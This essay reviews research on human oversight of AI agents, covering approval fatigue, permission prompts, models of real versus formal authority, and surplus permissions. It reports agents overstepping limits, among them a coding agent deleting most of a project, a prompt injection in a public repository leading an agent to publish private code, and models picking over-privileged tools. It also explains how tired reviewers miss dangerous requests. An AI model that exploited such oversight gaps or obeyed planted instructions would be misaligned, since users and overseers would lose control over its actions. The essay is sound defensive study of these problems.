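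People in this experiment settled few decisions with advance rules. Such rules are supposed to relieve approval fatigue by settling most decisions in advance, which leaves people more attention for the rest. The people who set rules saw 40% fewer prompts than those who approved every action, but they approved a larger share of the overreach that reached them. If they had refused prompts as often as the other group, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, roughly what the other group blocked, so nearly all the lost protection came from their answers to the prompts. The rules also didn't clearly save time. People spent 129 seconds setting rules and answering prompts, compared with 142 seconds for the group that approved every action, and that difference could easily be chance.

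Choosing "ask" was understandable, since people didn't know what the assistant would try, and "never" rules did block 11 required actions. But both private-data actions in the simulation were overreach, so "never" would have blocked no required actions there, and 23 of the 35 people still chose "ask".

Yan didn't ask the rule-writers why they approved so much. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with anything serious. The 66.8% could also partly reflect which actions reached them, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts from it. That can't explain the 20-point gap, which counts all seven overreach actions for everyone.

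The experiment also can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules, because the designs differed in who decided, when they decided and how broad each decision was. Four coarse categories may have pushed people towards "ask", and rules about particular recipients or amounts might have led to firmer answers. Yan assigned people at random at first, then recruited more for the rules design alone. The later recruits don't seem to have caused the result, since the gap was 25 points among the 94 people from the original sample.

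Some people may have been happy to have the insurance, even though they hadn't asked for it. Most people in every group approved the call to the airport. Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulation, Yan had asked people how the assistant should handle similar situations. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" was later asked to approve the matching action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

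No real money or messages were at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue to build up. The experiment shows that people may write rules that leave most of the prompts in place, but it did not test how they would answer those prompts after a month. The broad allow rules of Claude Code's users hint at what could happen. Many of those users had presumably answered hundreds of prompts before writing their rules, whereas Yan's participants wrote theirs before seeing any. People who start out asking to see every action may end up allowing nearly all of them, without ever writing many rules that refuse.

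Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, and their ratings didn't differ reliably, even though one design let through far more overreach. A company that judged the designs by user satisfaction would have missed this difference.

### What practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed and then surveyed software practitioners about how they supervise agents at work. Of the 115 people surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could give more than one answer. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some said they look only at particular details, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

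A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "I stopped caring", which closely fits the definition of habituation. Deadlines have a similar effect. Another interviewee said that with a job due in three hours, they wouldn't read anything and would only test the result before shipping it.

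The true share is probably higher than a third, as the researchers note, because people tend to overstate their diligence. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. Respondents were also recruited through professional contacts and online communities, and people who volunteer for a survey about permissions may care about them more than most.

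Because of these habits, Salerno and colleagues warn against permission systems that treat repeated approval as a preference. Yan suggests a compromise in which the system detects repeated approvals, such as for messages to one colleague, and asks the user to confirm a narrow rule. This is safer than learning the rule without asking, but the confirmation is another prompt, and someone who approved twenty messages without reading them may also approve the rule without reading it.

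In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of requests they didn't expect. If they do this, skimming the rest is a reasonable use of limited time, and their reviews provide more protection than a high approval rate suggests. But this approach fails when a dangerous request looks routine.

### Prompts that hide the damage

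Many dangerous requests look routine. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a flaw with no demonstrated harm.

User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, a prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what is in the script, so reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help.

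One user of the code editor Cursor turned off its delete protection so the agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Users often loosen a safeguard like this because it blocks legitimate work, and the looser setting then also allows actions they never had in mind.

Failures of review were less common than other causes, and many reports had several causes. The AI model's own mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the surrounding software, such as filters that an agent could get around with a different command, contributed to 218. These figures don't measure how often agents cause damage, because the reports come mostly from people who noticed a problem and complained publicly. An AI agent also did much of the labelling, though the researchers first labelled 100 reports by hand and reviewed the agent's output. Prompts might not have prevented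 the damage in the 80 cases where users had turned them off, since most of it would still have happened if those users had read prompts as Anthropic's testers did.

Showing reviewers more information seems to help them reject unsafe requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. A screen that added the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps cut this to 32.5%. A version that presented the same facts as a short statement of the consequences cut it to 24.2%, but the difference between the log and the statement could be due to chance. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the statement (85.8%) than with the conventional prompt (91.7%).

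The median decision took 33 seconds with the statement of consequences and 16 seconds with the conventional prompt. At that pace, the better screen would add about 14 minutes a day for somebody who answers 50 prompts, and its advantage might soon fade as the reviewer got used to it. The even split between safe and unsafe requests also probably made all the screens look more effective than they would be in practice. Most real agents make far fewer unsafe requests, and the rare-target effect suggests that reviewers would then miss a larger share of them.

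Zhong and colleagues propose asking people for approval less often and later. They built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did and undo it. In 11 tests with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes stayed in the staging area for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The user could still accept the final batch without reading it, but reviewing the actual changes once is less work than guessing what dozens of commands will do. An agent still needs the user's permission to open sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone.

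### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

The studies so far show that people check agents poorly. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", which they blame on how companies design and deploy agents.

Some argue that an agent's user has to do two jobs at once, getting a task done while judging the agent's steps, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. The more of the task the agent does, the less the user practises it, so the user gradually loses the skill and the grasp of the situation needed to spot a mistake. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because better automation leaves its operators less prepared for the times when they have to step in.

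Mitchell and colleagues add that weak oversight could affect how agents are trained. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems, and a tired user tends to approve a plan that sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers count these approvals as success, training will favour agents that produce such plans, whether or not developers intend it. The next user will then find it even easier not to check. The researchers describe this loop as a possibility and don't measure it.

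The evidence for lasting harm to people's judgment is weaker than the evidence for poor checking. Much of it comes from studies of chatbots and other kinds of automation, including an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. The experiments on approving agents' actions each lasted a single session, so they can't show that anyone's ability declined over months. A third of surveyed practitioners say they have become less careful, which is closer to what Mitchell and colleagues describe, but carelessness is easier to reverse than lost skill. Anthropic's usage data show that experienced people interrupted Claude Code more often, which suggests that some users change how they supervise rather than stopping.

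Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is still running. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, because using them takes attention, which people are short of. The experiment on approval screens partly supports both sides, because better screens prevented many unsafe approvals but people found them more demanding.

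They recommend six kinds of remedy, mostly drawn from earlier research:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The user records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Fewer, better-chosen decisions | The user reviews related changes as one batch |
| Monitoring of reviewers | Planted errors show whether the reviewer is still checking |
| Training and practice | Staff regularly do the work without AI |
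| Workload limits | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The person who approves doesn't benefit from the approval |

Two of the paper's monitoring ideas are new. One tracks whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, and the other checks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. The paper doesn't test any of the remedies, so the case for each depends on evidence from elsewhere.

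Breaks alone look like a weak remedy. Even when fresh, Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through, and breaks would do little about habituation, which doesn't depend on being tired.

Planted errors can measure how closely reviewers check, as in Anthropic's experiment, but it is less certain that they improve checking. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the detection rate, but they also raised false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring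 reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

Research on AI advice offers some support for adding friction, but users may dislike systems that make them think first, which gives companies a reason not to build them. Companies have more reason to build batch review because it saves time. It also suits Claude Code's users, who reject whole plans far more readily than individual requests.

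Role design addresses a cause of rubber-stamping that no prompt can fix, which is that the person approving an action may have a stake in it. A hospital can pay a second radiologist to read a scan, and a company can have someone with no stake in a payment approve it. A developer working alone with a coding agent has nobody else to check the agent's work, and benefits from every approval because it gets the job finished sooner.

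## Two models of an overloaded supervisor

A supervisor may approve requests unread because checking them isn't worth her time, or because too many requests have worn her out. The economists Aghion and Tirole, whose paper supplied the terms "formal authority" and "real authority", analysed a boss who has good reasons not to check. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires. In both models, supervisors lose control as their workload grows, but the remedies differ because rest helps only a tired reviewer.

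### Keeping the right to decide but losing control

Aghion and Tirole's model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and a subordinate, who makes proposals. They can carry out one project or none. The projects look identical until someone investigates them. The principal's favourite would bring her a profit of *B*, and the subordinate's favourite would bring him a private benefit of *b*, such as easier work or better career prospects. Some projects are bad enough that neither would pick one at random.

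The principal and the subordinate investigate separately. The principal has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. Each otherwise learns nothing. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite, whatever he recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because she expects it to be better than doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

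The subordinate has real authority when he is informed and she isn't:

probability that the subordinate has real authority = (1 − *E*)*e*

Suppose the agent is informed 90% of the time. If the principal has time to investigate and is informed 80% of the time, he has real authority over the decisions where he is informed and she isn't, which is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, of them. If her workload grows until she is informed only 5% of the time, his share rises to 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. She still has the formal right to overrule him on any decision.

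But that right has lost most of its practical effect. Aghion and Tirole point out that who holds the right to decide matters only when both parties are informed, because otherwise they follow whichever one knows the answer. In the example, both are informed in 72% of decisions at first and in 4.5% later. By then the company could formally give the decisions to the subordinate and few outcomes would change, though the principal would lose the option of paying attention again.

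### When the principal gains from checking less

Whether this is bad for the principal depends on congruence, the degree to which the two parties' interests match. If the subordinate's favourite goes ahead, the principal can expect a profit of α*B*, where α is above zero and at most 1. At α = 1, his favourite is as good for her as her own. Likewise, he can expect β*b* if her favourite goes ahead. Their payoffs are:

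principal: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − cost of her effort

subordinate: *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − cost of his effort

Each of them investigates until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in:

(1 − α*e*)*B* = marginal cost of the principal's effort

(1 − *E*)*b* = marginal cost of the subordinate's effort

The principal therefore checks less when her subordinate is well informed and shares her interests, since his proposal will probably be good anyway. The subordinate works less when he expects her to be informed, because she will then ignore his recommendation. When she is overloaded, each hour she spends checking takes more away from her other work, so *E* falls. He then expects to get his way more often, so his initiative, *e*, rises.

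In the earlier example, where *e* stayed at 0.9, the principal's expected profit, before the cost of her effort, would fall from 0.98*B* to about 0.91*B* if her interests and the agent's matched perfectly. Losing less than a tenth of her profit could be worthwhile, since she would save nearly all the time she spent investigating. At α = 0.5, her profit would fall from 0.89*B* to 0.48*B*.

The principal can do better if the subordinate responds with more initiative. Suppose *e* = 1 − *E*, which follows from a simple choice of effort cost. When *E* falls from 0.8 to 0.05, *e* rises from 0.2 to 0.95. With perfectly matched interests, her expected profit rises from 0.84*B* to 0.95*B*, not counting the time she saves. With α at 0.5, her expected profit falls from 0.82*B* to 0.50*B*, because a more energetic subordinate mostly pursues projects that suit him better than her. In this example, her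 profit rises only if α is above about 0.87.

Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should give a boss somewhat more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because the subordinates then know she won't have time to overrule them often. They add that a promise to play golf instead would be even better, but it wouldn't be credible.

### What changes when the subordinate is an AI system

Expecting to be overruled doesn't make an AI agent work less. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, assume that an AI system has no significant effort cost once someone has built it. If so, an overloaded supervisor who checks less saves time but doesn't get better proposals in return. The agent may finish sooner if it doesn't have to wait for approval, but that benefit has to be weighed against the bad proposals she no longer catches.

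Congruence still applies if an AI agent's proposals differ from what its user wants because it misunderstood the request, since the equations don't depend on the reason for the mismatch. The agent may also decide which options the user sees. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to argue that a system can gain real authority by choosing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off.

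The model assumes that an informed subordinate's proposal is, on average, better for the principal than doing nothing, which makes approving unread look more reasonable than it often is. Suppose one command in 1,000 is disastrous and the others are useful. Approving them all unread is better than approving none only if the disaster does less than 999 times as much harm as a useful command does good, and losing a production database could easily do more harm than that. Aghion and Tirole discuss a harmful project in a footnote. If the subordinate can supply evidence that the principal can verify, the principal can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate rules that project out. The principal's formal authority then still gives her some control even when she hasn't investigated.

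They also distinguish their model from monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, as with tax evasion or embezzlement. Closer monitoring makes people behave better, whereas closer supervision in their model discourages initiative. Judging an AI agent's plan for a new product fits their model fairly well. Screening its commands for destructive deletions is closer to monitoring, so their argument for leaving a subordinate alone is weak there.

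Urgency also encourages people to approve proposals unread. In one version of the model, the principal starts checking only after she hears the proposal, and the project earns nothing while she checks. Suppose she needs an hour on average to discover which project is best. If we ignore interest, checking is worthwhile only when the project will last longer than α/(1 − α) hours, which is one hour at α = 0.5 and nine hours at α = 0.9. A developer whose coding agent sits idle until she answers faces a similar choice at every prompt, and the more she trusts the agent, the less reason she has to delay it by checking.

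### Tests with people

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned the model into a laboratory game with 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich. In each round, two players had to choose one of 36 cards. One card was face up and paid both players a small, safe amount. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was best for the principal, another was best for the subordinate, and the other 33 paid nothing. Players paid for a chance to learn where the good cards were. The player without the right to decide could recommend a card.

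Principals, the players with the right to decide, behaved much as the model predicts. Informed principals chose their own best card every time. Those who had learned nothing followed the subordinate's recommendation in 94.1% of cases, although they couldn't see what the recommended card would pay.

The predictions about effort were less accurate. Players with the right to decide put more effort into getting informed than the model predicts, while 30% to 50% of subordinates put in none. Principals were also reluctant to give up the right to decide, handing it over only about 40% of the time when doing so would have raised their expected earnings, apparently partly because they disliked being overruled. If managers feel the same way, they may keep signing off on an AI system's decisions long after they have stopped influencing those decisions.

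The extra effort counts against the idea that people with the right to decide readily stop checking. But the players faced one decision at a time, with no others waiting, and knew exactly what it was worth to them. The experiment tests how people share authority when they have time to think, so it doesn't show how overload affects them.

Athey and colleagues adapt the model to an employee who works with an AI system. In one version, the employee has the final say but accepts the system's recommendation when he hasn't found the answer himself. The more often the system finds an answer, and the better its recommendations suit him, the less effort he makes. He can therefore stop checking even if his workload hasn't grown.

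The employer can end up worse off even if the system always recommends what is best for her. Suppose α is 0.8 for the employee's choices. With the simple effort cost used earlier, an employee without the system always finds his preferred project, and the employer expects 0.8*B*. If she adds a system that finds the answer 60% of the time, and its recommendations suit him as well as his own favourite, he finds the answer himself only 40% of the time. Her expected profit falls to 0.68*B*. In this example, the system has to succeed at least 80% of the time to be worth having. Athey and colleagues conclude that some employers might do better with a deliberately less reliable system.

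Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a similar prediction by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés. He gave some recruiters recommendations from an algorithm and randomly varied its quality. Recruiters with the better algorithm assessed the applications less accurately than recruiters with the worse one, who spent more time on them. Both groups had the same workload, so fatigue is unlikely to explain the difference. The result fits the idea that people check less when they expect the system to be right.

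### A reviewer with a fixed capacity

Turan's reviewer doesn't weigh the value of checking. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends only on how many requests have already come through:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*))

Load is the number of requests reviewed so far, and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and stays there.

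Suppose an agent sends 100 requests for review and one of them, at a random position, is dangerous. The reviewer can't miss it among the first 25. Over the next 40, the chance of a miss climbs from 2% to 80% and averages 41%. For the last 35, it is 80%. The overall chance of a miss is:

(25 × 0 + 40 × 0.41 + 35 × 0.80) / 100 ≈ 44%

Sending the reviewer fewer requests could lower this figure. Suppose an automated guard scores each of the 100 actions for risk, refers the riskiest 25 to the reviewer and lets the other 75 run. The reviewer catches any dangerous action among those 25, so a dangerous action runs only if the guard fails to refer it. Referring 25 actions is therefore safer than referring all 100 if the guard has more than about a 56% chance of referring the dangerous one.

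As the guard refers more actions, it lets fewer dangerous ones run unreviewed, but the reviewer gets more tired and misses more of the dangerous ones referred. The safest referral rate balances these two errors. Turan looked for that rate using 125 sample actions by a coding agent, such as installing a software package or deploying code. Simple rules scored the clear cases for risk, and an AI model scored the rest. Turan then varied the score above which the guard referred an action to the simulated reviewer.

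| Reviewer's capacity (*C*) | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if all are referred |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer's capacity was 25, referring 64% of the actions instead of all of them cut the share of dangerous actions missed from 57% to 42%. In a separate calculation that ignored fatigue and counted a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a false alarm, it was better to refer almost everything, so the case for asking less often depends on reviewer fatigue.

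### How far the simulation can be trusted

This result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, which Turan says was not fitted to data on people. Turan chose the curve's rate of decline and its 20% minimum, and assumed that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake.

The 125 actions also aren't typical of an agent's ordinary work. Turan picked mostly hard cases and labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An agent that proposes one dangerous action in 1,000 might need a very different referral rate, so 64% isn't a target for real systems.

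It isn't even clear which actions should count as dangerous. Turan labeled the actions, and an AI model also rated them as three simulated reviewers, who were told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. These reviewers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. The three reviewers' majority view matched Turan's labels 74% of the time.

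The formula also shows that fatigue makes fewer referrals safer only if the guard is better than chance at spotting dangerous actions. If the guard chose which actions to refer at random, referring everything would be safest, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five.

The order of the requests matters too. An extra referral does harm only if it tires the reviewer before a dangerous action arrives. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding the others at the end would do no harm, and the reviewer would catch a fifth of any dangerous ones among them, so the safest rate would again be 100%. A coding agent that needs an answer before its next step usually can't sort its requests this way, but a system that holds changes for review in one batch could.

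Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which assumes a different curve. Its simulated expert improves over the first few cases, then declines along an S-shaped curve. In one version, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and can fall towards 50%. The expert doesn't recover during a session but starts fresh in the next one.

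Zhang and colleagues trained a system to decide which cases to send to this expert, based on both the image and the expert's workload so far. It can send a hard case to a fresh expert and leave a similar one to the AI when the expert is tired. In tests on sets of images, it outperformed methods that assume a person's accuracy never changes, including when the experts had fatigue curves that weren't in its training. All the experts were simulated, so the results support the method only if real experts tire in roughly this way.

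Either remedy for fatigue lets an AI system make more decisions by itself. A guard that refers 64% of actions to a person decides the other 36% itself. That may be safer, but it lets the AI system do more without asking.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Both models predict that heavily loaded supervisors will let more bad decisions through, so finding that overloaded people approve nearly everything wouldn't show which model is right. They make different predictions about other observations:

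| What changes | If checking isn't worth the time | If the reviewer is tired |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has just rested | May still approve requests unread | Catches most bad requests |
| More requests arrive in one sitting | No decline if each remains equally worth checking | Catches fewer as the sitting goes on |
| Each request becomes quicker to check | Checks more | No improvement if the number of requests stays the same |
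| A mistake becomes more costly | Checks more | No improvement |

Aghion and Tirole's explanation would be less plausible if reviewers kept approving requests without reading them even when checking was quick, mistakes would hurt them, and they had reason to doubt the system. Turan's would be less plausible if reviewers missed as many dangerous requests at the start of a sitting as at the end, or if removing harmless requests didn't help them catch dangerous ones. Both explanations may well apply to real reviewers. Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted commands even when fresh, which the fatigue curve can't explain, but they did worse later, which is at least consistent with tiring.

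How often a supervisor overrules a system is a poor measure of who has real authority. Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates may not propose projects they expect the boss to reject. They suggest also looking at whom the decisions benefit. For an AI system, one could check whether final decisions follow its recommendations even when the evidence in the file points the other way.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, show how hard the explanations are to separate. They studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers wrote fewer comments. The researchers think the most likely cause is habituation under a growing workload, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code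 as closely. In Aghion and Tirole's model, however, a principal who has good reason to trust her subordinate checks less. Yu and colleagues didn't measure whether the code had improved, so they couldn't tell whether the extra trust was justified. Their data are also a weak test of Turan's curve, because they cover months rather than single sittings.

Neither model allows for reviewers who lose the ability to check, as Mitchell and colleagues fear. Turan's reviewer would be perfect again if the count of requests started over, and Aghion and Tirole's principal would investigate again once she had time. If reviewers still couldn't spot bad decisions after their organisation cut their workload, gave them time to rest and penalised them for mistakes, lost skill would explain the failure better than either model does.

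## Unused permissions in cloud accounts and phone apps

A permission that a reviewer grants while tired stays in force until somebody removes it. The best evidence on how many surplus permissions exist comes from cloud accounts, workplace software and phones. Most of it concerns people and ordinary programs, but AI agents now often take over their access.

### Why granting is easier than removing

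Only missing permissions hold up work, so administrators get plenty of requests to grant access and hardly any to remove it. An administrator who removes a permission that looks unused may break a report that runs once a year, and he will get the blame. If he leaves it alone, it may well never cause harm, and any harm it does cause will come later and may not be traced to him. Often he can't find out what the permission was for, because the person who granted it has left.

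Programs' accounts are harder to clean up than employees' accounts. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* notes that an employee has recorded start and end dates, while a program's account can fall out of use. Developers sometimes write the account's credentials into their code, so deleting it can have unexpected effects.

An account can also gain permissions that nobody meant to give it. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, a joint study with the data-security company Cyera, looked at companies that use the customer database Salesforce. These companies managed over 80% of access through profiles, which bundle many permissions together. When an administrator adds a permission to a profile for one team, everyone else with that profile gets it too.

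Cloud providers change such bundles themselves. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) reports that in December 2021 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accidentally added permission to read stored files to a ready-made policy for its support service. AWS had meant to allow access only to information about the files.

### A model of the build-up

A simple formula describes how permissions accumulate:

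S(t+1) = (1 − *w*)S(t) + *g*

Suppose an agent starts with no permissions and gets four new ones each month. If nobody withdraws any, it has 48 after a year, and the total keeps rising. If somebody withdraws 10% of its existing permissions each month, it has about 29 after a year, and the total levels off at 40, where four withdrawals a month cancel out four grants. In general, the total levels off at the number of monthly grants divided by the share of permissions withdrawn each month.

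A low withdrawal rate is hard to spot early on. If 2% of the agent's permissions are withdrawn each month, it has 43 after a year, only 14 more than at 10%, but its total will eventually level off near 200 instead of 40. An organisation that checks its agents after one year could easily conclude that it has no serious problem.

The formula counts all permissions, including those the agent needs. If the agent needs 15 of its 40 permissions at any given time, the other 25 are surplus. The formula also weights all permissions equally, although one grant of administrator rights can matter more than the other 39 combined.

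### How much access people and programs use

Microsoft has published three reports on the gap between granted and used permissions in its customers' cloud accounts: the *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, the *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* and a 2024 report. Oso and Cyera studied workplace applications, and Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied small programs that run on AWS.

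| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | Over 150 organisations | More than 90% of accounts used under 5% of their permissions |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Over 500 risk assessments | Accounts used 1% of permissions (programs' accounts, under 5%) |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 209 million accounts | Accounts used 2% of permissions (programs' accounts, 3%) |
| Oso and Cyera, 2026 | 2.4 million workers, 3.6 billion permissions | Workers used 4% of permissions in 90 days |
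| Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026 | 789 open-source applications | 47.7% had surplus permissions |

The first four results come from companies that sell tools for managing access, and their reports recommend those tools. Oso's founder writes in *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* that he had wanted such figures for years to show customers how much surplus access they had. Oso acknowledges that its sample consists of companies that already pay for tools to manage access and data. It believes its study is the first of its kind, although Microsoft had been publishing similar figures since 2021.

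A permission that nobody used for 90 days may still be needed. An accountant may close the books once a year, and an engineer may need to restore a backup only after a disaster. But Oso's way of counting also misses some unused access. If a worker can read 500 documents and reads one, Oso counts her permission to read documents as fully used.

Much of Oso's gap comes from people who don't use an application at all. In most applications, only four in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days. Active workers used 17% of their permissions. Closing dormant accounts would therefore remove a lot of access without anyone working out which permissions an active employee needs.

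Microsoft's percentages are low partly because more than half of the accounts had access to all permissions and all resources. Microsoft counted about 51,000 permissions across the major clouds in 2023, so an administrator who used 500 of them would have used only 1%. The count was 40,000 a year earlier. An account with access to everything gains each new permission automatically, so the share it uses can fall even if nobody grants it anything.

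The academics Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied code instead of activity, which can make a permission that is needed but rarely used look unnecessary. Their software worked out which permissions each of 1,293 small programs could need, then compared these with the permissions its developers had given it. On average, the programs had 419 permissions and needed 1.55.

Applications varied widely around that average. The researchers found no surplus permissions in more than half of them, while others used wildcards, which are rules that grant a whole family of permissions at once. One wildcard allows all 106 actions on Amazon's storage service. The sample came from public code projects, so it may not represent what companies run.

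Comparable figures for AI agents are scarce. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Of these, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth, which can issue limited, expiring access. These figures don't measure how much of their access agents use. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of security threats, asserts that such servers gain permissions as developers add features and never lose them when developers drop features, but it gives no count.

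### When an agent inherits a person's access

A permission can go unused for years because its holder has no reason to use it. A sales manager may be able to delete every customer record, but she may not know this, and she would expect to lose her job if she deleted them. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) argues that an agent with her account has none of these restraints. The joint study measured what human workers did, so this claim about agents is a prediction. Companies do seem to be giving agents such access, though. An earlier version of Oso's report cites research by the security company CyberArk, which found that 45% of enterprises apply the same privileged-access controls to agents as to people.

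Some evidence suggests that agents use more authority than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test of 11 AI models in 544 scenarios. Six of the models chose a tool with more privileges than the task needed in more than 30% of cases.

Even if agents were as careful as people, they would wrongly use surplus permissions more often because they act faster. Suppose one action in 100,000 wrongly uses a surplus permission. A worker who takes 100 actions a day would do this about once every four working years, while an agent that takes 10,000 would do it every ten days.

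Agents can also fall for instructions that a person would ignore. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that uses its owner's personal token for GitHub, a site where developers store code. Such a token can let the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the owner can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository requires only two read-only tools. In a reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The user could have published that material herself, but would not have done so on a stranger's instruction.

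A read-only token for one repository would have stopped the attack. But the owner's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code. Issuing a new token for each job is much more trouble than keeping a broad one that always works. Kiro, a coding agent involved in an AWS outage, had likewise been using an operator's role.

### How Android withdraws permissions

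Android 11, which Google released in 2020, automatically withdraws permissions from unused apps. If someone doesn't use an app for a few months, the phone resets the permissions the app obtained through prompts, such as access to the camera or location. This has the same effect as choosing "Deny" in the settings, and the app has to ask again when the user next opens it. On Android 12 or later, the phone also stops the app's background jobs and notifications and deletes its temporary files.

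Google's *App hibernation* documentation defines "use" quite broadly. An app counts as used if the user opens it or taps one of its notifications, or if another app calls on it, as happens with password managers. Dismissing a notification doesn't count. Android exempts some apps, including those in a work profile, and developers can ask the user to switch off the permission reset. Google suggests this for apps that mostly work in the background, such as those that report the location of family members.

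*Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* (Visontay and Jiang, 2021) announced that Google would extend Android's permission auto-reset to phones running Android 6 to 10 from December 2021. TechRadar's *Millions of older Android phones will soon get a crucial privacy upgrade* estimated that this could affect as many as two billion devices. But by default the reset applies only to apps built for Android 11 or later. Users have to switch it on for older apps, so an app whose developer abandoned it in 2019 keeps its permissions unless the user acts.

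Google has published little about the effects of Android's permission resets. N-Marandi (2021) reported in *What's new in Android Privacy* that Android had reset permissions for 8.5 million apps in the previous 14 days. This presumably counts each phone's copy of an app separately, since there are not that many different Android apps in use. The figure shows that the system withdraws permissions on a large scale. It doesn't show whether less private data leaked, or how many of the permissions users later granted again, which would indicate how often the reset removed something people wanted.

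Automatic withdrawal of unused permissions doesn't depend on anyone remembering it. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), a study of app users and developers, no participant mentioned Android's automatic checks. The researchers thought this might reflect a lack of awareness. A permission prompt is useless if users aren't aware of it, but an automatic reset works almost as well without their awareness.

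The larger limitation is that Android checks for unused apps rather than unused permissions. An app that someone opens every day keeps its microphone access even if it last needed it three years ago. The same rule would do little about an office agent that runs every morning, even if the agent no longer used many of its permissions. An equivalent for agents would have to record when the agent last used each permission.

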